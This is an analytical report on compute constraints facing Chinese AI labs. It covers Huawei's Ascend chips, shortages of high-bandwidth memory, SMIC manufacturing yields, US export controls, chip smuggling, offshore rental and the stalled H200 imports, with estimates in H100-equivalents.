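# Compute constraints on Chinese frontier AI labs: domestic chips, supernodes and ties to the state

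## Compute, accelerators and the Chinese labs

Compute is the computing power available to train and run AI models. It comes from accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic these models require. The best known are the graphics processors (GPUs) made by the American company Nvidia. A developer's compute depends on how many accelerators it has, how fast they are, and how much of that speed it manages to use. Chinese developers have far less compute than American ones because the United States restricts the export of advanced chips to China and Chinese factories cannot yet make enough of their own. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates in *AI chips* that about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. These shares are based on where the chips are located. Chinese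 firms also rent chips in other countries, so they can use more than 10% of the total, though outsiders can estimate only roughly how much more.

### Training and inference

A language model consists of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a procedure for combining them with a text. Training sets the parameters. In pre-training, the long first stage, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) throughout an enormous body of text, and after each batch of predictions the training software shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the errors. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, the software scores the attempts, and further adjustments make successful attempts more likely. Inference means running the finished model for users.

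Training and inference overlap because reinforcement learning needs huge numbers of attempts, and producing an attempt is inference. MiniMax, a start-up in Shanghai, says reinforcement learning and evaluation take up 30–40% of its research and development compute. A lab whose chips are good only at inference can therefore still use them for a fair part of its development work.

Training takes many accelerators because it requires so much arithmetic; Epoch AI puts the number for a leading model in the tens of thousands. Inference takes many accelerators just to hold the model in memory. MiniMax's newest model, M4, released in early December 2026, has 2.74 trillion parameters, which fill 2.74 terabytes at one byte each. The Ascend 950DT, the newest accelerator from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has 144 gigabytes of memory, so storing M4 takes twenty of them. M4 is a mixture-of-experts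 model, which means it uses only some of its parameters, in this case 66 billion, for any one token. All of them still have to stay in memory, because the next token may need a different 66 billion.

### What limits a chip

Manufacturers quote arithmetic speed in FLOPS, floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) per second. A petaFLOPS is a million billion FLOPS. The figure means little without the precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number. Halving the precision roughly doubles the speed, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains, and over the past decade developers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Huawei's Ascend 950 runs at 1 petaFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic and 2 in 4-bit.

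An accelerator also has to fetch the numbers it works on, which often takes longer than the arithmetic, even with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the processor for fast access. At one byte per parameter, writing one token for one user with M4 involves reading 66 gigabytes and doing about 132 billion operations, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. A 950DT reads 4 terabytes a second, enough for about 60 such tokens, while its arithmetic units could process more than 7,000. Spreading the model over twenty chips multiplies both numbers by twenty, so the ratio stays the same. Operators recover much of the lost capacity by answering many users together, so that one reading of the parameters serves several of them. But each conversation has its own store of intermediate results, the KV cache, which takes up memory and which the chip must read again for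 every new token.

Reading a prompt takes less memory bandwidth than writing an answer because the chip can process the prompt's tokens together. Huawei therefore sells two versions of the Ascend 950 with the same processor but different memory. The 950PR, for reading prompts, has cheaper memory that delivers 1.6 terabytes a second, while the 950DT, for writing answers, has memory that delivers 4 terabytes a second. MiniMax says high-bandwidth memory (HBM) capacity was a primary constraint on making full use of its chips while it developed M4. It attributes this to the limited supply of HBM in China and the growing length of the texts its models handle.

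The links between chips also limit training speed. Each accelerator handles a slice of the work and has to exchange results with the others at every step. As the cluster grows, the exchange takes a larger share of the time and leaves arithmetic units idle, so doubling the number of chips less than doubles the work done. This is a bigger problem for anyone who uses more chips to make up for weaker ones, as Huawei does with its supernodes. A supernode is a group of accelerators joined by links fast enough for them to work much like one machine.

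Software also affects how close a chip gets to its theoretical peak speed. Programs run on Nvidia's chips through a layer called CUDA, which programmers have refined for nearly two decades, and on Huawei's through a newer one called CANN.

### The H100-equivalent

To add up chips of different makes and ages, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the H100, the accelerator that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The definition in Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* rests on one number, the peak rate of dense 8-bit operations ("dense" means that the chip gets no credit for skipping zeros):

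H100e of a chip = its peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ those of an H100

An Ascend 950 does about 1 petaFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic and an H100 does about 2, so one Ascend 950 is about 0.5 H100e and 100,000 of them are about 50,000 H100e. The table gives approximate values for the chips that matter most in China. The Nvidia values are derived from unit counts, totals and comparisons in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. The Huawei values come from Epoch AI.

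| Chip | Designer | H100e per chip | How it reached Chinese users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia | 0.32 | Legal sale until October 2022 |
| H800 | Nvidia | 1.0 | Legal sale until October 2023 |
| H20 | Nvidia | 0.15 | Legal sale until April 2025 |
| B200 | Nvidia | 2.5 | Smuggling, or rental abroad |
| Ascend 910B | Huawei | 0.35 | Chinese design |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 0.77 | Chinese design |
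| Ascend 950 | Huawei | 0.5 | Chinese design |

H100e is a crude unit. It leaves out memory, so the 950PR and the 950DT both count as 0.5 although one reads its memory two and a half times as fast as the other. The mismatch is worse for the H20, which Nvidia designed with low computing speed and a lot of memory bandwidth. It counts as only 0.15 H100e, although ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at serving users. The unit also leaves out the speed of connections between chips, so the H800 scores the same as the H100 even though Nvidia slowed its connections. Finally, the conversion assumes that software reaches the same fraction of peak speed on every chip, which nobody currently believes of Huawei's and Nvidia's chips.

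Some of the inputs are also uncertain. Published 16-bit speeds for versions of the 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion operations a second. There is no published 8-bit speed for the 910C, and *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) assumes that it is double the 16-bit speed. This assumption may partly explain why Huawei's 2025 chip comes out ahead of its 2026 successor in the table. Part of the drop is probably real, since Huawei cut the area of processor silicon by about 40% between the two.

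Counting in H100e undervalues the H20s that Chinese firms bought for inference and probably overvalues their Ascends. Better measures are being developed. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares hardware by memory and communication between chips as well as by arithmetic. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year by Li's index, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Almost every published estimate of Chinese compute is still in H100e, which is accurate enough to show fivefold or tenfold gaps, but differences of 20 or 30% are not very reliable.

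### The labs

Chinese developers of large models differ most in where their money and machines come from. The large platforms are internet companies that earn their money from other businesses and run their own data centres. Alibaba, an online retailer with a big cloud-computing arm, makes the Qwen models and designs accelerators through its subsidiary T-Head. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, makes the Doubao models and chatbot. Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat and a large games business, makes the Hunyuan models. Baidu, the search company, makes the Ernie models and also has a chip business, Kunlunxin.

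The independent start-ups live from their models, and four of them stand out.

- DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund and became famous abroad with its R1 model in January 2025. The newest model on DeepSeek's release list is V4.1-Flash-1017, from 17 October 2026, an update to its lighter line; the heavier V4-Pro left its preview stage in August.
- Moonshot AI, in Beijing, makes the Kimi models. Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. The company followed it with an upgrade in late October, which China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) describes without a version number. It is presumably the Kimi K3.1 against which MiniMax compares M4.
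- MiniMax, whose latest model is M4, calls it the leading Chinese and open-source model on most of the tasks it tried, and gave its announcement the subtitle "The Intelligence Frontier Under Compute Constraints".
- Zhipu, in Beijing, trades abroad as Z.ai. Its latest model is GLM-5.4, which went to subscribers of its coding service in November 2026, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026).

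Start-ups mostly lack data centres on the scale of the platforms', and this shapes their position more than their models do. Benjamin Ho, an equities strategist at Maybank, expects Chinese AI companies to compete fiercely for scarce domestic compute. He considers Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba best placed because they invested early in domestic data centres and hardware, while Moonshot and MiniMax would have to rent from their rivals (Kok, Yew and Ng, *China’s AI chip crunch deepens after US curbs*, 2026). *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) similarly describes DeepSeek as having the models but being unable to buy the compute it needs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* distinguishes the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns. This distinction matters because many labs rent, so a start-up can train a very large model while owning almost no compute.

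Other developers are state-owned or have close ties to the state. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which makes the Intern models, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which built one of the first very large Chinese models, Wu Dao, in 2021, are research institutes with government backing. China Telecom, a state-owned telephone operator, trains models under the name TeleChat. iFlytek, which makes the Spark models, is a listed company that grew out of the University of Science and Technology of China and is best known for speech recognition. There is no sharp line between these developers and the start-ups. Zhipu, for example, began as an offshoot of Tsinghua University and has local-government funds among its investors. These ties also differ in kind, since a university origin is very different from a state shareholder or a government contract.

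### The American controls to 2025

The earliest American controls covered chipmaking equipment and particular Chinese companies. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department extended them to advanced AI chips in general, using thresholds that combined arithmetic speed and link speed. Nvidia then released the A800 and H800, which had nearly the same arithmetic speed as the A100 and H100 but slower links. Chinese customers bought about 237,000 of them in the year before the department restricted those chips too, in October 2023. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had reduced arithmetic speed but ample memory. Nvidia sold roughly 1.5 million of these in China before the department stopped the sales in April 2025, though it relaxed some of the rules later that year. Over the same period the United States and several allies also restricted exports of the most advanced chipmaking machines and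 high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is why Huawei depends on a separate manufacturing chain. Chinese companies could still largely rent chips abroad until new American rules took effect on 19 November 2026.

A Chinese lab can therefore get compute from domestic factories, from foreign chips bought or smuggled into the country, or from data centres abroad. The total supply from these sources doesn't determine which labs get the compute or whether ties to the state help, because a favoured lab can have plenty while the country is short of chips. It is also far from clear how much better the models would be with more compute, since labs in this position have released models of nearly three trillion parameters.

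## How many AI chips China can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produces about 80% of China's domestic AI compute, so the supply of Chinese chips depends mostly on its Ascend line. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, with about 4% of the total computing power of the chips Nvidia will sell that year. The main limit on production is memory. Huawei's production so far has relied partly on dies from Taiwan and memory from South Korea that American rules now bar it from buying.

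### Logic dies

Huawei designs the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic in its Ascend chips, and a contract manufacturer prints many copies on each silicon wafer. American export rules stop TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, from taking these orders, so SMIC, China's leading contract manufacturer, makes the dies.

SMIC can't buy the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, so it uses older machines and prints the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and raises the risk of faults. Its best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used to make Nvidia's new Rubin chip. Epoch AI expects TSMC's chips to stay about twice as dense until 2030, since SMIC's next process should increase density by only about 20%.

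Huawei can make up for low density with bigger dies, but fewer of those work. Defects fall more or less evenly across a wafer, so the yield (the share of dies that work) shrinks exponentially with area:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

Epoch AI illustrates this with the Kirin 9020, a Huawei phone chip of 137 mm². If 70% of those dies work, the same defect density leaves only 12% of 800 mm² dies working. The formula gives about 18% for the 665 mm² dies in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main chip of 2025, and 35% for the 400 mm² dies in the Ascend 950. Both chips contain two dies, and the smaller ones give Huawei more than three times as many good dies per wafer but make the chip about a third slower. The 70% is an assumption, but SMIC's yields seem to be poor. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports of yields below 50% for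 SMIC's 7-nanometre process and 90% for TSMC's.

TSMC made some of the dies in earlier Ascends. In 2024 Huawei got around export controls by buying about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another Chinese firm, Sophgo. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) count more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, enough for 1.4 million 910Cs, in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a study by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. In September 2025 they expected Huawei to use up these dies within nine months.

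Analysts disagree about whether SMIC can make up the shortfall. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025), thinks the 950's lower speed may be a sign that SMIC is struggling and that TSMC made nearly all the earlier dies. Patel and colleagues think SMIC has plenty of capacity. They conservatively estimate that it can make 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below in 2026, and 80,000 in 2027.

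A rough calculation suggests that the supply of logic dies doesn't limit production. For 1.5 million chips like the 950, SMIC needs three million good dies. At a 35% yield, that takes about 60,000 wafers, or one month of its 2026 capacity. Phone chips and other customers compete for the same wafers, but yields would have to be several times worse before logic dies became the limit. The 950's smaller dies are enough to explain why it is slower.

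### High-bandwidth memory

HBM consists of 8 or 12 thin memory dies, stacked and connected by vertical wires. Three companies, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, make nearly all of it. The United States announced controls on HBM sales to China on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of that month. Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China between the announcement and the deadline, according to Patel and colleagues, who put the total Chinese stockpile at 13 million. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips.

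China's own HBM comes from CXMT, its largest maker of ordinary memory chips (DRAM), and the much smaller XMC. CXMT has plenty of factory capacity but uses little of it for HBM. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, expect it to process about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, close to Micron's 385,000. They expect about 30,000 of those to go to HBM, up from about 5,000 of 265,000 at the end of 2025. The share is small partly because the worldwide memory shortage has made ordinary DRAM more profitable than HBM. CXMT's operating margin was about 70% in the first quarter of 2026.

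HBM is also hard to make. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) cites an October Reuters report that CXMT would start producing HBM3E, a recent generation, within two months, although only 20–30% of its chips worked. At SK Hynix, around 70% work. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reports that CXMT has begun making HBM3E in small quantities. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by 25 November, and that Huawei was shipping chips with HBM whose source it hadn't named.

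This shortage probably explains why Huawei split the Ascend 950 in two. When the 950PR went into mass production in early 2026, CXMT could already make large amounts of LPDDR, a cheaper and slower memory common in phones. Huawei could use LPDDR in the 950PR, for reading prompts, and save HBM for the 950DT. Huawei presents the 950's memory as HBM of its own design, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025). Epoch AI doubts that the 950PR uses HBM, because a purported photograph shows its memory too far from the logic dies. The 950PR has the same 128 gigabytes of memory as the 910C and half the bandwidth.

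Prices also suggest that memory is the limit. By September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT, 20–50% more than two months earlier, because of the cost of HBM, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), which cites Reuters. Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000, at which the 950DT would offer as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300 at $40,000. At $37,000 it offers about half as much.

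In the last step, packaging, a contractor mounts the logic dies and HBM on a silicon base with dense wiring. A failure can waste both good dies and good HBM, and Epoch AI assumes that one package in five fails. China has several large packaging companies with decades of experience, and packaging doesn't seem to limit output for now.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI takes each supply of memory in turn and works out how many chips it could complete.

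The 950PR needs no HBM. The estimate is 750,000 units, the number Huawei reportedly planned to ship. Epoch AI judges that CXMT could supply enough slower memory for that many chips.

The 910C depends on stockpiled memory. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the 13 million stacks went to Huawei, or 166 million gigabytes at 16 gigabytes a stack. In late 2024 and 2025 Huawei built about 300,000 910Bs with 64 gigabytes each and 610,000 910Cs with 128 gigabytes each. These used about 122 million gigabytes, including memory lost in failed packages. The remaining 45 million or so are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs at the same failure rate. Epoch AI adds another 150,000 because it thinks memory smuggled into China in 2025 went into that year's chips and left more of the stockpile for 2026.

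The 950DT needs newer memory than the stockpile contains. Epoch AI estimates that CXMT and XMC can supply enough for 240,000 units and smugglers enough for 80,000, all with 96 gigabytes instead of 144.

| Chip | Memory | Units | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower Chinese memory | 750,000 | 0.5 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 0.77 | 330,000 |
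| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.5 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.5 | 40,000 |
| All | | 1,500,000 | 0.58 | 870,000 |

Epoch AI's own total is 880,000 H100e, and the difference is due to rounding. Half the units contain no HBM, and about one in six has Chinese HBM.

Nvidia's output for the year is 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100e, which works out at 3.9 H100e per chip. Nvidia therefore makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and each is nearly seven times as fast:

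(5.9 million ÷ 1.5 million) × (3.9 ÷ 0.59) ≈ 3.9 × 6.6 ≈ 26

Epoch AI rounds this to 25. The two factors multiply, so Huawei would still be almost seven times behind even if it made as many chips as Nvidia.

### How uncertain the estimate is

At the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals that most favor Huawei, its output rises from just under 4% of Nvidia's to 6%, or about 1.4 million H100e. The 950DT estimate looks the least certain. Epoch AI treats CXMT's 30,000 HBM wafers a month as the rate at the end of 2026 and allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip. Together, these assumptions cut the estimate of what Huawei can make with Chinese HBM to a quarter, so the estimate would be much higher if CXMT started faster. But news from the autumn suggests a slower start. If Chinese HBM was still not in volume production in late November, the estimate of 240,000 chips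 is probably too high. Removing all of them would lower the total by 120,000 H100e, or about 14%.

The estimates of smuggled memory are also weak. Epoch AI infers them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, converts the excess revenue into a quantity of memory using an assumed price, and calls the result highly speculative.

Even past production is in dispute. In June 2025, the US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips that year, while sources close to Huawei expected 300,000 to 400,000. Patel and colleagues estimated 805,000 and Epoch AI 800,000. McGuire attributes a much lower 2025 estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips to SemiAnalysis, but that is close to Patel and colleagues' 2026 forecast for chips made with only Chinese HBM. The higher 2025 estimates seem better founded because they include the foreign dies and memory Huawei had in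 stock.

For 2026, McGuire assumed Huawei would make one million chips in a middle case and two million in an aggressive one. Even in the aggressive case, Huawei's output was only about 4% of Nvidia's, partly because McGuire assumed more Nvidia chips than Epoch AI does. Huawei would therefore still be far behind if the estimate of its Ascend chips were off by half a million in either direction.

### Chinese memory alone, and smuggled memory

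The stockpile should run out in 2026, so Epoch AI also estimates what Huawei could make using only HBM from CXMT and XMC. Huawei would produce about 1% of Nvidia's compute or less in each year to 2028, when it would make just under one million H100e and Nvidia nearly 100 million. The gap is more than 20-fold even at the extremes of the confidence intervals. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT's HBM capacity grows to 55,000 wafers a month in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028, and that Huawei's share of it falls from 75% to 65% as other Chinese designers compete for it.

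Huawei's total output of computing power equals the memory it can get multiplied by the computing power it pairs with each gigabyte, so its gap with Nvidia can be split into the same two factors.

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei with Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute | About 200 times | About 100 times |

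Memory accounts for most of the gap in 2026. By 2028 CXMT has many more HBM wafers and better yields, so the gap in memory supply shrinks. The gap in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows, because Nvidia's chips are getting faster without a matching increase in memory. Rubin Ultra, Nvidia's top chip of 2028, was supposed to have a terabyte of memory, but Nvidia is reportedly considering as little as 192 gigabytes because HBM is scarce. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes. Huawei could also put less memory on each chip, but it would then need more logic silicon per gigabyte, and SMIC's capacity could become the limit.

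Measured by memory bandwidth, Chinese HBM alone gets Huawei a little further, to 1.4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028.

This scenario probably underestimates Huawei because it leaves out chips without HBM, which make up half of all Ascends in 2026. Epoch AI saw no sign that Huawei planned more such chips. But in September 2026, Huawei announced a 960PR for the third quarter of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). If it uses cheap memory like the 950PR and is as fast as the 960 is planned to be (about 1 H100e), a million of them would double the 2028 estimate. That would still be about 2% of Nvidia's output.

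Smuggling could in principle add more. Epoch AI models a case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese makers, which raises Huawei's output to about 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's. The smuggled memory would cost over $40 billion at $15 a gigabyte, which Epoch AI calls very conservative. Prices have since risen far above that. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a report by The Information in which a broker in Shenzhen says one unit of HBM3E now costs about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. If a unit is one stack of 24 or 36 gigabytes, that is more than $110 a gigabyte, and the scenario's memory would cost about $300 billion or more. The broker is anonymous, but the scenario would be implausible even at a price many times lower.

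### More optimistic forecasts

The largest estimates of Chinese production assume that memory is no obstacle. On that assumption, Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could produce more than five million 910Cs in 2026, and that SMIC could make dies for tens of millions of Ascends a year if it made nothing else. Huawei is also building its own factories, and spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024. With Chinese HBM alone, however, Patel and colleagues forecast only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, close to Epoch AI's 240,000 950DTs. Most of the logic capacity would therefore be idle for lack of memory. Even five million 910Cs would equal about 3.9 million H100e, a sixth of Nvidia's output for 2026.

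Optimism about China's AI chip production thus depends mainly on CXMT. Patel and colleagues think the country could make tens of millions of HBM stacks a year with less than half of CXMT's wafers. CXMT would have to raise its yields and convert its production lines, which takes equipment it hadn't installed in 2025. It would also have to give up profitable sales of ordinary memory. Wang and colleagues expect the Chinese government to push it toward HBM, and their forecast of 100,000 HBM wafers a month in 2028, which Epoch AI uses, already accounts for some of this pressure.

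Epoch AI also estimated a generous case for 2030, in which China can make two million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30% of that capacity for HBM. Huawei's output would then reach 12 to 18 million H100e, or 12–18% of what Nvidia should make in 2028. This estimate is much rougher than the others because it relies on guessed specifications for a chip that Huawei hasn't described. Still, it suggests that the shortage of Chinese HBM could ease a great deal by 2030 while the gap in compute stays large.

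### Huawei's roadmap to 2031

In September 2025 Huawei planned to release the Ascend 960 in late 2027 and the 970 in late 2028 (Caixin Global, 2025). A year later it split the 960 into two versions, as it had the 950, and moved the training version, the 960DT, forward three quarters to the first quarter of 2027. Peddie (2026) notes in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei admitted at the event where it announced this change that it can't make enough chips to meet demand.

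The earlier date gives buyers faster chips sooner but does little to raise output. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* lists the originally planned 960 at 2 petaFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic and 288 gigabytes of memory, twice the speed of the 950DT and three times the memory of its 96-gigabyte version. If the 960DT keeps these specifications, it will provide about a third less compute per gigabyte of HBM than the 96-gigabyte 950DT. Buyers may still prefer the 960DT because each chip holds more of a model. Stan relays that Huawei has told some customers the 960DT will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some to find the memory themselves. That would be unlikely if Chinese-made HBM were plentiful in early 2027, though the report relies heavily on anonymous sources.

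The 970 should double the speed again to 4 petaFLOPS, four times that of the 950. SMIC's processes can't provide much of that gain, so most of it has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Huawei's progress to 2028 therefore depends on packaging, and each extra die in a package makes a failure more expensive.

From 2030 Huawei plans to stack logic dies on top of each other, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Splitting a circuit across two layers fits more transistors into the same footprint and shortens some of the wires between them. Huawei is trying it first on phone chips, which are small and run cool. It says the first folded Kirin, from 2026, is 54% denser than its predecessor and either uses 41% less power or reaches a 13% higher peak clock speed, depending on the settings. On Huawei's roadmap, density rises slowly until 2030, then jumps by more than a third in 2031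 to 400 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint, which the company says would match a 1.4-nanometre process.

Epoch AI expects the first folded Ascend, the 990, in 2030. Yield makes it difficult to scale up from a phone chip. At a 70% yield, about half of two-die Kirin stacks work (0.7 × 0.7), but at a 12% yield, only about 1% of stacks made from 800 mm² dies do. This assumes the dies aren't tested before bonding. Losses could be much smaller, because machines exist that pick out good dies and bond them one at a time, and current export rules don't cover them. Heat is a harder problem, since a phone chip draws about 10 watts and an Ascend hundreds. Nvidia should have stacked logic in 2028 with its Feynman generation, on a 1.6-nanometre process, so LogicFolding could help Huawei a lot without reducing Nvidia's lead.

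### Other Chinese chipmakers

If Huawei accounts for 80% of domestic AI compute, its 880,000 H100e in 2026 imply a domestic total of about 1.1 million, including about 220,000 from other companies. That total is about 5% of Nvidia's output. The estimate is rough because the 80% is a round number and the other companies are growing.

Cambricon, in Beijing, is the most prominent of them. By September 2026 it had raised the indicated price of its next chip, tentatively called the 690, by 20–30% in two months, according to a Reuters report cited by China Economic Review. Two smaller designers, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, made similar increases, so the same HBM shortage seems to affect them all. Cambricon could get more logic dies as Huawei's own factories come into use and free capacity at SMIC.

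Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin are also increasing production, and each has its parent company as a large customer. Moore Threads and Biren design GPUs for outside buyers and don't have that advantage. Biren's BR100 chip of 2022 could, on paper, do 1,024 trillion 16-bit operations a second, slightly more than Nvidia's H100. Biren relied on TSMC to make it, and Blablová and Rahman report that export restrictions on TSMC's wafers kept the chip off the market.

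More chip designers won't add much to China's total while HBM is the limit, because each stack that goes to Cambricon or Baidu is one fewer for Huawei. Designers can add to the total by using slower memory, as Huawei did with the 950PR, or HBM from abroad. The gap between China and the US is also wider than the comparison with Nvidia suggests, because Nvidia uses only about half of the world's HBM, and Google and AMD make large numbers of accelerators too.

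## Access to foreign chips, at home and abroad

ChinaTalk estimated that foreign chips made up about two-thirds of the compute available to Chinese firms in spring 2026. Chinese firms had bought some of these chips legally and smugglers had brought in others, but the largest group was in data centres outside China that rent out computing power over the internet. Both legal channels, buying and renting, narrowed in November 2026. Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the H200, the fastest chip it could legally sell to China, while the Chinese government was holding up about 600,000 of them in Hong Kong. Two days later, a new American rule on renting compute abroad took effect.

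### How much came through each channel

ChinaTalk estimated the chips from each channel separately. For legal purchases and Chinese-made chips, it used Epoch AI's sales data and company reports. Nobody publishes such figures for smuggled or rented chips, so it ran simulations. It set a range of plausible values for each unknown, such as the size of a foreign cluster, then drew from those ranges at random many thousands of times, adding up the results each time. The table shows the middle estimates and the ranges that should contain the true figure 90% of the time.

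| Channel | H100e | 90% range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 | 16% |
| All | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% |

ChinaTalk is confident in its total only to within an order of magnitude, but other evidence suggests the total is more accurate than that. A companion article estimated how much compute China needs to train and serve its models and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. The three channels inside China come to 1.8 million H100e, or 9% of the 20 million Epoch AI had counted worldwide. This is close to Epoch AI's figure of about 10%, though ChinaTalk uses some of the same data. A reader of the article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's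 AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOPS at the end of 2025. If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 does about 1 petaFLOPS, it equals about 1.6 million H100e.

The offshore share of compute has fallen since the spring. Chinese factories should add about 1.1 million H100e in 2026. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected about one million H100e of offshore compute by the end of the year, almost the same as ChinaTalk's figure. Adding the year's domestic output to ChinaTalk's numbers lowers the offshore share to about a quarter. Kok and colleagues report that Sigrid Wang, an analyst at the Chinese advisory firm Hutong Research, puts it at roughly 30%.

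### Legal purchases and the H200

Most of the legally bought chips are models that Nvidia can no longer sell in China. H20s account for about half of the 460,000 H100e and H800s for a quarter. The rest are A100s, A800s and a small number of AMD accelerators. Because H100e understates the H20's usefulness for inference, the legal purchases add more inference capacity than their 16% share suggests.

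The H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so it counts as about 1 H100e, nearly seven times as much as an H20 and twice as much as Huawei's Ascend 950. The United States barred sales of the H200 to China until late 2025, when President Trump said after a summit with Xi Jinping that he would allow sales to approved customers.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, turned this promise into a rule (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). BIS had presumed it would refuse a licence to export such a chip to China, but it now judges each application separately. The exporter has to show that the sale won't take factory capacity away from American customers and that the buyer has adequate security procedures. BIS also requires independent testing of the chip in the United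 States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to go to the United States for testing before they go to China, and the US government charges a 25% tariff on arrival there.

BIS then licensed sales of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November, reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", so they are not evidence of how many chips China received. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were among ten Chinese companies approved to buy H200s. The committee highlighted four Chinese companies, and Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) notes that all four are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military backing.

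The Chinese government has restricted imports of Nvidia's H200 chips. In early November, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing hadn't approved large-scale imports (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 in recent months, and intermediaries had brought in small additional quantities. In July, The Information had reported that Chinese officials were willing to let Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek buy limited numbers for training, with total approvals possibly below 200,000. The officials wanted companies to give priority to Chinese processors for inference.

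Beijing's limit has therefore been much tighter than Washington's. Beijing wants to reduce dependence on American technology, presumably in part by guaranteeing a market for Chinese accelerators. The policy sacrifices a lot of compute in the short run, since 600,000 H200s provide about 600,000 H100e, or roughly 70% of what Huawei should produce in all of 2026. The 600,000 figure comes from anonymous sources, but it is plausible given that 879,000 chips were licensed.

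Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on an earnings call on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and had left them out of its forecast. She said Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter to 25 October. She gave no reason for the halt and didn't say whether it was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The $2.4 billion can't have paid for the whole stock in Hong Kong, since that would be only $4,000 a chip. Most of those chips must have been sold in other quarters or by other sellers, or Nvidia hasn't yet counted them as sold.

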